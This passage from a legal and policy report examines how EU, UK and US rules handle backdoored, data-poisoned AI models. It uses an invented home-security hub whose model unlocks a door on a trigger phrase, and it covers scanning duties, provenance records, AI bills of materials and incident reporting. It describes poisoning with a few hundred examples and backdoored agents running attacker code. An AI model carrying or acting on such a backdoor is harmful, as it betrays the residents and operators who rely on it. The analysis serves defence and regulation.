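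The Act does not say whether a manufacturer must run such a scan. The right level of diligence depends on the component and its risk. Now that researchers have published scanning methods, a regulator could reasonably expect a manufacturer to scan a model that controls a front door, but would find it harder to justify requiring a scan of a model that suggests recipes. Technical standards may eventually settle this. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. No such standard was available under the Act on 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The standards bodies' deadline for the two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling,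 was 31 October.

The home-security hub will probably face a stricter procedure than most products. The Act lists smart door locks, alarm systems and general-purpose home assistants as "important" products. Their manufacturers can assess compliance themselves only if they apply suitable harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise an independent body must examine the product. That body will review the technical documents and run tests on specimens, but ordinary tests alone are likely to miss the backdoor too.

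Other requirements could protect the resident better, because the integrator can meet them without finding the backdoor. Products must limit the ways an attacker can reach them, protect data and commands against unauthorised changes, reduce the impact of an incident, and keep essential functions available afterwards. A hub that lets one model both unlock the door and erase the only copies of the family's photographs seems weak on several of these points. The integrator could have required a PIN to open the lock and kept deleted files for a month.

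After the sale, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities and regularly test the product's security for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. According to Orrick, the Commission does not consider it enough to repeat the same tests, and manufacturers must also review whether new threats or discoveries call for different ones. An integrator that sold its hubs before a suitable scanner existed may therefore have to scan the model once a scanner becomes available, which could uncover the dormant backdoors in the other households' hubs.

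The manufacturer must then fix the problem "without delay", which is difficult with a poisoned model. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, a seminar presentation (Garberding, 2026), compares the options. A company can add filters within hours, but they leave the underlying problem in place. Fine-tuning takes days and reduces the risk without removing it. Full retraining takes weeks or months and "could work", but it would fail if the developer reused the poisoned data. In the meantime, the integrator could remove the most dangerous effect by sending an update that disconnects the model from the lock.

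CMS warns that breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. It also says manufacturers are as liable for third-party components as for their own software. That is broadly right for the security of the finished product, but Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence, not to guarantee that every component is uncompromised. According to Orrick, integrating an open-source component also does not make a company responsible for that component's own compliance with the Act.

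### Whether published weights count as open source

A developer that gives its model away may have no duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's page about open source, the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes software that its maker does not monetise. Charging a price would bring the model within the Act, and so would requiring users to hand over personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. According to Orrick, offering paid support as a separate option would not bring the model within the Act.

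The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for the development of particular open-source products. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators, but authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. A company that offers both a free and a paid version of its software has a steward's duties for the free one.

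All of this depends on whether the model is open source. The Act treats software as open source only if its "source code" is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software, but it does not define what a model's source code is.

One argument is that publishing the weights is enough, because developers who want to change a model usually fine-tune its weights, which doesn't require the original training data. The opposing argument is that source code lets people see how a program works and rebuild it, while weights allow neither, much like a compiled program that users can run but can't easily read. The second argument is stronger for security. Part of the case for trusting open-source software is that outsiders can inspect it, but if an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, publishing only the weights leaves out the evidence those outsiders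 would most need.

Other definitions fall between these positions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI, to which its *EU AI Act and CRA* page refers readers. That definition requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, but not necessarily the data itself. The AI Act exempts open-source models from only some of its duties. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, a condition covered in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models. They do not have to publish the training data.

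A developer that publishes only weights would therefore take a risk by relying on the Cyber Resilience Act's open-source exemption. Its claim to the exemption would be much stronger if it also published its training code and a detailed description of its data.

Some well-known "open" models may not meet the Act's definition because they restrict use or access. Garberding uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example of an open-source supply chain, but the model's licence prohibits some uses and requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, so it does not clearly grant all the rights the Act requires. Orrick reports that code shared only on a "restricted or conditional basis" does not qualify.

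The Act covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge. If free weights do not meet the definition, a company that releases them to attract customers to its paid services could therefore be a manufacturer with the full set of duties. The integrator's position would barely change, because it must exercise due diligence in either case.

Hosting platforms have the fewest duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. A platform such as Hugging Face therefore has no general duty under the Act to scan the models that others upload, unless it also supplies them commercially. The recitals mention hosting as one way of acting as a steward, but a steward supports specific products, which fits a software foundation better than a platform with millions of unrelated models.

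### When fine-tuning makes a company the manufacturer

Garberding ends with an open question. If a start-up fine-tunes Llama 3.1 and another company builds the result into a product, should the model's developer, the start-up or the deployer be responsible for compliance? The Act gives a fairly clear answer for the finished product. The company that sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, whether or not it fine-tuned the model. The home-security integrator would still be the manufacturer if it had used the downloaded model unchanged.

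A company that changes a model already on the market and supplies the new version to others becomes its manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose. CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of such a change. That is a sensible warning, but the legal test concerns risk and purpose, not the technique. Fine-tuning a model on a customer's own product names might not be a substantial modification if the original manufacturer expected it and covered it in its risk assessment, whereas training a text assistant to operate door locks almost certainly would be.

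A company that modifies only part of a product usually takes on duties for that part alone. This limit may give little protection to a company that fine-tunes a model, because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network. The company would struggle to show that it had left the security of the rest unaffected.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff does not become a manufacturer in this way, because it does not supply the model to anyone else. The Act would therefore not require it to check its training records for poisoning. That would change if the hospital later sold the model to other hospitals, although separate EU rules might apply if the model counted as a medical device.

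### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It explicitly covers data poisoning and model poisoning, and requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, but only "where appropriate". The article does not specify any test or acceptable failure rate. A provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it) could comply and still miss a backdoor.

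Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two routes into the category. One covers eight areas of use listed in Annex III of the Act. The other covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, but only if the relevant product law also requires an independent body to assess the product.

Annex III includes recruitment systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. An attacker could poison such a system so that any application containing a certain phrase goes to the top of the list. From 2 December 2027, the system's provider must have taken appropriate measures against this kind of attack.

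These rules may not cover the home-security assistant, although its backdoor could get someone hurt. Controlling a private household's locks is not one of the eight areas. The hub is radio equipment, which is on the list of regulated products, but manufacturers can often assess radio equipment themselves if they follow harmonised standards. In that case the AI inside is not high-risk. If the integrator could not follow the standards in full and needed an independent assessment, the part that controls the lock might count as a safety component, and duties would apply from August 2028. The assistant could also fall under the biometrics area of Annex III if it identified strangers by their faces.

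A seller cannot always avoid the high-risk category by describing its product as general-purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises its office assistant as good at comparing CVs could therefore not rely on a ban on recruitment uses in its terms of service.

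The two Acts can classify the same system differently. The home-security hub is an "important" product under the Cyber Resilience Act but may not be high-risk under the AI Act. A recruitment service that employers use only through a browser is high-risk under the AI Act but generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If an employer installs the recruitment system on its own computers, both Acts apply. The provider can then satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and showing this in its declaration of conformity. Its risk assessment must take data poisoning into account.

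### What developers must tell integrators

An integrator that has to protect a high-risk system needs information from the companies that supplied its parts. Article 25 of the AI Act covers this relationship. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer would become a provider by turning a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants.

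The original provider must then help the new one. After the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The access could be especially valuable because an integrator who can examine the model's internals could scan for a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about and so cannot disclose. The Act's wording is only "targeted technical access", so the parties may disagree about whether this includes the weights. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

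A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires companies that supply components, tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how this requirement will work for models that thousands of people download without contacting the developer.

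Article 53 applies even if the final product is not high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. It must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned it, but need not include the data itself. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. An integrator might learn from these documents that a model was trained on a dataset that researchers have since found to be poisoned, but would not learn that an apparently clean dataset contained a few hundred malicious examples.

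Open-source developers do not have to provide the documentation for integrators, unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". They still have to publish the summary. If the developer in the home-security case qualifies for this exemption, the integrator may receive only the summary.

The developer might not even owe the summary, because a small household model may not count as general-purpose. The European Commission uses a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations for training, alongside a test of what the model can generate. A common estimate of the operations needed is

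6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

A model with 4 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. A narrowly specialised model could fall outside the category even above the threshold. The Commission also expects a company that fine-tunes a model to become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Few integrators use that much, so most will be entitled to receive the documentation and will not have to write it.

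Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce that risk and protect the model against attack. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that its measures range from curating training data to controlling access.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI used it to write its baseline standard on AI security, so the two have much the same content. Both set out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. The main difference is that the code is a British policy document, while ETSI's members have adopted the standard for use across Europe.

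Both are more specific about models than the Cyber Resilience Act. They tell companies to include data poisoning when they analyse threats. A company that uses a poorly documented model should record why, assess the risk and add safeguards. It should also repeat evaluations of a published model before using it, instead of relying on the developer's results. The code acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and tells them to record where the data came from.

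For the home-security integrator, this would mean testing the downloaded model itself and writing down why it trusts the model. Neither document specifically requires a backdoor scan.

Neither the code nor the standard is legally binding on its own. Where the standard says "shall", it sets a requirement only for companies that want to claim they meet it. A customer can make either document binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and a court might treat either as evidence of what a careful company would do. The UK does have binding security rules for consumer devices like the hub, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. These rules cover passwords, a contact point for reporting security problems and information about how long the device will receive security updates, but they do not require anyone to check the model.

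## Can records of a model's origin reveal a compromise?

Under the UK code and the ETSI standard, companies should record where their training data came from. Such records rarely expose a backdoor by themselves. They are more useful after someone finds poisoned data by other means, because companies can use them to work out which models and products it affected. Some records can also reveal a narrower kind of tampering, in which someone changes a file after its publisher releases it.

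### Signatures, hashes and training logs

To sign a model, a developer first computes a hash, or checksum, of the weights. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature. If *W* is the published file and *H* the hash function, then

signature = Sign(secret key, *H*(*W*)).

An integrator that downloads a file *W′* computes *H*(*W′*) and uses the developer's public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one weight differs, so it would detect if an attacker had swapped the weights on the hosting platform, provided the integrator got the public key from somewhere the attacker did not control.

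In the home-security case, the check would pass. The attacker poisoned the dataset before the developer trained the model, so the developer signed weights that already contained the backdoor.

The signature could still be useful evidence after the burglary. If the integrator's stored copy of the download matches the signature, nobody tampered with the file on its way from the developer. The corruption must then have happened either before the developer signed the model or after the integrator received it, for instance during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature does not cover the version in the hub, and the integrator has to sign that version.

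A dataset hash identifies the exact version of a dataset and reveals later changes. This can sometimes prevent poisoning. If a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses with a hash of each item, the developer can discard any item that has changed, for instance because an attacker has bought the domain. The developer will also lose some harmless pages that their owners have updated, and keep any poison that was there when the publisher computed the hashes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) likewise notes that checksums and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

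The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source's version, origin, hash and any processing. It also recommends signed copies of the model from intermediate stages of training, and training logs that reveal tampering. A log can reveal tampering if each entry includes a hash of the previous one, because a changed entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next. Such a log could help an employer identify an insider who altered the training code.

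A dishonest developer could still write a false log. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research tools that address this, including AICert, which uses secure hardware to tie a model to a particular training configuration and set of dataset hashes. A buyer could then check that the weights came from the process the developer described, which an ordinary checksum cannot show. But if an honest developer used a poisoned dataset, the hardware would only confirm that the model was trained on it.

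### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials puts this information into a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of an ordinary program. Companies mostly use two machine-readable formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX can link a model to a dataset through a relationship called "trainedOn". CycloneDX treats a model as a component and lets the author attach a description of its data and limitations, and a list of the models it was derived from.

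The formats have fields for information, but companies do not agree on which ones they must fill in. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, consider this the main obstacle to wider use of the formats, because customers don't know what to ask for and toolmakers don't know what to build.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance with about 50 fields, including hashes of models and datasets, a model's parent models, and the origin of each dataset. The law firm Morgan Lewis' note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. Friedman and Leiserson object that optional fields cannot serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. These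 objections are fair, but the fields that matter most for tracing a poisoned dataset, such as names, versions and hashes, are among the clearest.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published with foreign partners in July 2026, covers software in general and adds no fields for AI. It also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, which a company might take to include model weights. But it has a useful rule that SBOM authors should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

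The following invented record for the home-security assistant is a simplified version of the G7 list and uses CISA's rule for gaps.

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | The integrator, 14 September 2026, after fine-tuning | Shows who vouches for the record and which stage it covers |
| System | Home-security assistant, version 2.1 | Links the record to hubs sold |
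| Model hash | 7c1e…90ab | Identifies the exact weights in the hub |
| Parent model | Household-4B, version 1.0, hash e52f…17d3 | Links the hub to the developer's model |
| Fine-tuning data | Integrator's own recordings, version 5, hash 03bd…6f28 | Lets an expert check whether the integrator's data has changed |
| Parent's training data | HouseCommands, version 3, hash unknown; other datasets withheld by the developer | Links the hub to one public dataset and shows that the list is incomplete |
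| Dataset origin | Public contributions; contributors unknown | Shows that outsiders could add examples |
| Known vulnerabilities | None | Gives the position on the date of the record |
| Signature | The integrator's | Shows that nobody has changed the record since |

Every entry in this record is true, but none reveals the backdoor. A careful reader might notice that anonymous contributors supplied training data for a product that unlocks doors, but that is only a reason to test the model. The signature protects the record from alteration but does not show that its contents are accurate or complete.

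### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose a researcher later finds the doctored voice commands in HouseCommands. With good records, the companies could trace them as follows:

1. The data supplier compares versions of the dataset and finds that the doctored examples first appeared in version 3. It publishes the version number, the hash and the examples.
2. The developer searches its training manifests. It used version 3 for Household-4B and version 2 for an older model, so it can rule out the older one.
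3. The hosting platform searches for models whose pages name Household-4B as a parent.
4. The integrator searches its bills of materials for the hash of Household-4B and finds it in versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the assistant.
5. The integrator compares those versions with its sales and update records, which gives it a list of affected hubs, including those in which the backdoor is dormant.

This produces a list of products that were exposed to the poisoned data, but some of them may not have a backdoor. The developer's filters may have removed the doctored examples, or there may have been too few to create one. The integrator still has to test its model, but testing is now much easier because the doctored examples contain the trigger. An engineer can say the trigger phrase to a hub in a laboratory and see whether the lock opens.

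The search could miss other products built from the same model. Suppose a hobbyist merges Household-4B with another model by averaging their weights:

*W*<sub>merged</sub> = ½*W*<sub>A</sub> + ½*W*<sub>B</sub>.

The merged file has a new hash that does not resemble either parent's. If the hobbyist names only the other parent, the platform's search will not find the merged model, which may have inherited the backdoor. Friedman and Leiserson note that a model's descent is hard to document precisely after merging or extensive retraining. Cesarano and Monperrus write that existing systems for certifying how software was built cannot represent a model with several parents from different organisations.

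A start-up might instead distil Household-4B, which means training a new model on its answers. An accurate list of the files the start-up used could then omit the weights and the original dataset, because it copied neither. The backdoor may not carry over if the start-up's questions never include the trigger. But unless the start-up recorded which model it used as a teacher, it may not realise that it needs to check for the backdoor.

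The record of a model's origin can also be lost after ordinary fine-tuning. A reseller fine-tunes Household-4B and uploads it under a new name without mentioning the parent. A second hub manufacturer downloads it and accurately records everything it knows. When the alert arrives, the manufacturer searches its records for Household-4B, finds nothing and tells its customers they are safe. An expert with both files could probably spot the relationship, because light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, but somebody would first have to suspect a connection.

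Under CISA's guidance, recipients of a good SBOM should be able to conclude that a vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. For training data, that conclusion is safe only if every earlier company kept complete records and passed them on. The second manufacturer should have told its customers that it did not know.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list all the image generators derived from it. Although this was not a poisoning attack, anyone trying to recall the affected models would have faced the same problem as after one.

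### How complete published records are

Erfan and colleagues measured how complete a bill of materials would be if a company built it from public information. They ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool turns each model's page into a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and no record scored above 69.

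Even those scores flatter the records. Every record got full marks in a category worth 20 points, which covers items such as the format's name and the record's serial number. These identify the record and tell a buyer nothing about the model. The fields that would matter in a recall were much emptier:

| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Any training dataset | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
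| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description, not just placeholder text | 0.2% |

Several other fields, including the one for information about training, were empty in every record. The tool probably missed this information, since it is unlikely that none of the nearly 98,000 pages contained any. The 39% figure is more informative, and it suggests that a search by dataset name would miss most models. The figure was 65% for models with a linked research paper and 35% for the rest. However, even a page that names a dataset may not give its version, which the developer in the example needed to rule out its older model.

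The largest developers don't necessarily publish more about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their models and practices. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, which may partly reflect a harder test, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

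A high score on the index would not guarantee that anyone could trace a poisoned source, either. The index covers only a company's five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, such as licensing or web scraping. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could easily use a source that no company would list.

### Which laws require records

Three laws require some record of what went into a model or product, though one of them does not yet apply.

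| Law | Who must keep or publish the record | Who may see it | Could it identify a poisoned dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (SBOM), from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Regulators on request; others only if the manufacturer agrees | Probably not, but it may identify the model |
| AI Act (public summary of training content), since 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Anyone | Sometimes, if the dataset is large and public |
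| California's AB 2013, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Anyone | Possibly by name, but not necessarily by version |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's technical documentation to include an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components, meaning those the manufacturer included directly. The home-security hub's SBOM should list the downloaded model if a regulator treats weights as software. It would not normally list HouseCommands, because the dataset isn't in the hub. The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM, so the resident may need a court order to see it.

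The EU's public summary contains less detail. Developers must use the European Commission's template, which requires them to name the large public datasets they used. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used of its type, such as text or audio. For scraped material, developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them, and smaller companies list fewer. HouseCommands would probably fall below the 3% threshold and need only a general description. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues could all have come from domains that developers may leave out. Models on the market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

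AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any cleaning, and the collection period. The collection period could be particularly helpful, because a developer that stopped collecting data before an attack can rule out that the attack affected its model. But the law does not require version numbers or hashes, and a developer might argue that a general description of its sources is enough.

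The California law also applies to companies further down the supply chain than the EU summary requirement does. It counts a company as a developer if it substantially modifies a generative system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. If the home-security integrator sold its hubs in California, it might have to publish a summary itself. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, a term that includes physical safety, but an assistant that also manages the family's files would probably not qualify.

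None of these laws would have led the integrator to the backdoor before the burglary. The AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems are more detailed and cover the origin of training data, but the hub may not be high-risk. Private and public buyers can ask for more in their contracts.

### Secrecy, cost and help to attackers

Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Competitors could learn from a list of datasets how a developer achieved its results, and the list could also lead to copyright claims. xAI raised the trade-secret objection in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013.

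Friedman and Leiserson reply that a bill of materials should keep the field and mark the information as missing, so that customers at least know about the gap. They also suggest requiring companies to keep full records internally and answer specific questions about them. In a recall, a customer could ask a developer whether it had trained on version 3 of HouseCommands, and the developer could answer without revealing anything else. This resolves most of the secrecy objection. Publishing only hashes would protect secrets less well, because a competitor can hash any public dataset and look for a match.

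When records are private, customers must trust the developer's answers. Friedman and Leiserson point to contract law and penalties for false claims as safeguards, but these may not help much if the developer has closed down or lost its records. A regulator or independent custodian could reduce that risk by holding a sealed copy.

The objection that records are too expensive is weaker for a developer that keeps them during training. Hashing a dataset takes far less computing than training a model on it, although hashing is harder for collections that change constantly. Reconstructing a model's history years later is much more expensive and may be impossible. Small companies could still face a real burden if every customer asks for different information in a different format, as Friedman and Leiserson warn. This is a reason to adopt a short common list, which could begin with the names, versions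 and hashes of parent models and datasets.

Detailed records could also help attackers. An attacker could use a public list of a model's data sources to choose what to poison, and a burglar could use a public list of products built on Household-4B to choose which hubs to try. Listing well-known datasets adds only a modest risk, since attackers can already guess that developers use them. Listing the products is more serious, especially after a backdoor is discovered and before it is repaired. CISA's guidance allows companies to restrict access to an SBOM as long as the people who need it can get it promptly. For the hub, it would make sense to publish the affected dataset version immediately but share the list of vulnerable products only with regulators, manufacturers and customers until the integrator has disconnected the model from the lock.

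## Who must be told when a compromise is found, and how soon?

Most reporting duties start only when someone uses a backdoor or is harmed by it. A company that finds a dormant one in December 2026 will often have no clear duty to tell anyone.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw in the product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround exists |
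| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | The same | An incident that damages or could damage the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour report |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | Serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
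| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | Data breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a very large model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar developers, to the state | The same | 72 hours |
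| Form 8-K | Company with publicly traded shares, to investors | Cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure companies, to the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |

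A supplier may also owe notice under a contract, such as the 72-hour notice that the US General Services Administration seeks from AI suppliers.

### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The most important duty for the maker of the home-security hub comes from Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026. The maker files its report on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the maker takes its main security decisions. That team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

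The duty also covers hubs sold before September 2026, including those the maker no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But a maker that knew of an attack before then does not have to report it.

The 24-hour reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the maker a reasonable degree of certainty that the event is reportable. A customer's complaint can provide that certainty, but a resident's report that the lock opened by itself may not, because the cause could be a faulty motor. Orrick reports that the European Commission wants companies to interpret "becoming aware" as they do under the GDPR's guidelines, which allow a short investigation first. A maker that leaves the complaint unread for a month would have trouble relying on that allowance.

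The first report only has to identify the event as reportable and list the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available. The 72-hour report adds the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the maker and users can do about them. The final report on an exploited vulnerability covers its severity and impact, the fix, and anything known about the attacker.

The maker must also inform affected users and, "where appropriate", all users. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the maker is too slow, the CSIRT can inform users itself. After a severe incident, the CSIRT can also inform the public or order the maker to do so.

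The maker must report the flaw even if it is in a model that the maker got from someone else. The model's developer must also report it if the developer has placed the model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*. A developer that publishes a genuinely open-source model without monetising it has no duty to report. Open-source stewards will have a limited reporting duty from 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A model that customers can use only online generally falls outside the Act, so its operator has no reporting duty under Article 14 unless the model is part of the operator's own product.

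From 11 December 2027, Article 13(6) will separately require a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also share any fix it has developed, where appropriate. This duty applies even without an attack, so it will cover a dormant backdoor. Until then, the hub's integrator can legally repair its own product without telling the model's developer.

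### A backdoor that nobody has used

The Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A backdoor meets this definition as soon as it exists. But a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission, so a backdoor does not qualify if nobody has spoken the trigger phrase to a hub.

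Treating the poisoning itself as exploitation of the model stretches the definition too far. The attacker exploited a weakness in how the dataset's publisher accepted contributions, and thereby created a new flaw in the hub. Recital 68 also describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people and results from someone "making use of a flaw" in the product. It adds that makers should not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing. The European Commission gives the example of a laboratory that finds an unpatched flaw while testing a product for its maker. Without evidence of earlier malicious use, the maker does not have to report it.

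After the burglary, the integrator's report should cover every hub it has sold, including those in homes where the backdoor is still dormant. They all have the same flaw, and someone has now used it.

If a burglar uses the backdoor in one company's hub, it is less clear whether a competitor whose hub contains the same model must report it too. Addleshaw Goddard thinks the competitor need not report a flaw that nobody has exploited in its own product. The Commission's FAQs give a narrower exemption, for a flaw that *cannot* be exploited in the product, and the Act requires only that the flaw was exploited "in a system", without specifying whose. The competitor would be safer to report, since it knows that someone has the phrase and is willing to use it.

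The duty to report severe incidents is more likely to cover a dormant backdoor, because it includes incidents that have not yet harmed a user. An incident is severe if it affects, or is capable of affecting, a product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". It is also severe if it is "capable of leading to the introduction or execution of malicious code" in the product or the user's systems. A backdoor that can open a home's front door and erase the family's files easily meets the first test.

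There must still have been an *incident*, which EU law defines as an event that compromises data or services. According to Recital 68, severe incidents affect the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes. It gives the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates. Such an attack is reportable even before the code has harmed a customer. By analogy, a manufacturer's duty to report a backdoor would depend on how the backdoor got in.

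| How the backdoor got into the hub | Must the integrator report it, if nobody has used it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the weights on the integrator's server | Almost certainly |
| An employee poisoned the integrator's fine-tuning data | Probably |
| An attacker replaced the file on the hosting platform before the integrator downloaded it | Arguable: the break-in happened elsewhere, but the corrupted file entered the integrator's production |
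| An attacker added examples to a public dataset before the developer trained the model | Doubtful: nobody broke into the integrator's systems, which worked as intended |

The invented case belongs in the last row. A regulator could object that the integrator's development process was affected, since it produced a hub with a backdoor. Article 14 gives this argument some support, since it doesn't require the incident to begin on the manufacturer's premises. However, if every corrupted component counted as an incident, manufacturers would have to report many vulnerabilities that Recital 68 exempts when good-faith testers find them. The narrower interpretation therefore seems more likely, but no court has decided the point.

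The Act does not define "malicious code", so it is unclear whether poisoned weights meet that test. Weights are not code in the ordinary sense, but poisoned ones make a legitimate program do what the attacker wants, which is also the purpose of malicious code. The answer will rarely affect whether an incident counts as severe. If a backdoored agent downloads and runs an attacker's program, as the agents trained by Hu and colleagues tried to do, the backdoor is capable of leading to the execution of malicious code in the ordinary sense. If the agent only misuses a lock, the incident can still be severe because the lock is an important function.

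A maker that is unsure of the classification can report voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard recommends considering this. Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase the maker's liability. The platform did not yet accept voluntary reports when ENISA updated its guidance on 15 October 2026, so the maker would have to contact a CSIRT directly.

An older EU law, on radio equipment, may require a report anyway. Under it, a manufacturer must immediately inform national authorities if it has reason to believe that a device breaches the rules and presents a risk. A hub that would erase a family's photographs on hearing a trigger phrase arguably breaches the rules on protecting personal data, which have applied since August 2025, even if no one has spoken the phrase.

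From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will add further duties for dormant flaws. Once a manufacturer has released a security update, it will have to publish information about the flaw it fixed, although it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Importers and distributors will have to tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of. If the product presents a "significant cybersecurity risk", they will also have to tell the authorities immediately. The Act does not give the manufacturer an equivalent duty, so a shop that learned of the backdoor might have to alert a regulator even if the company that built the hub did not have to.

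### Serious incidents under the AI Act

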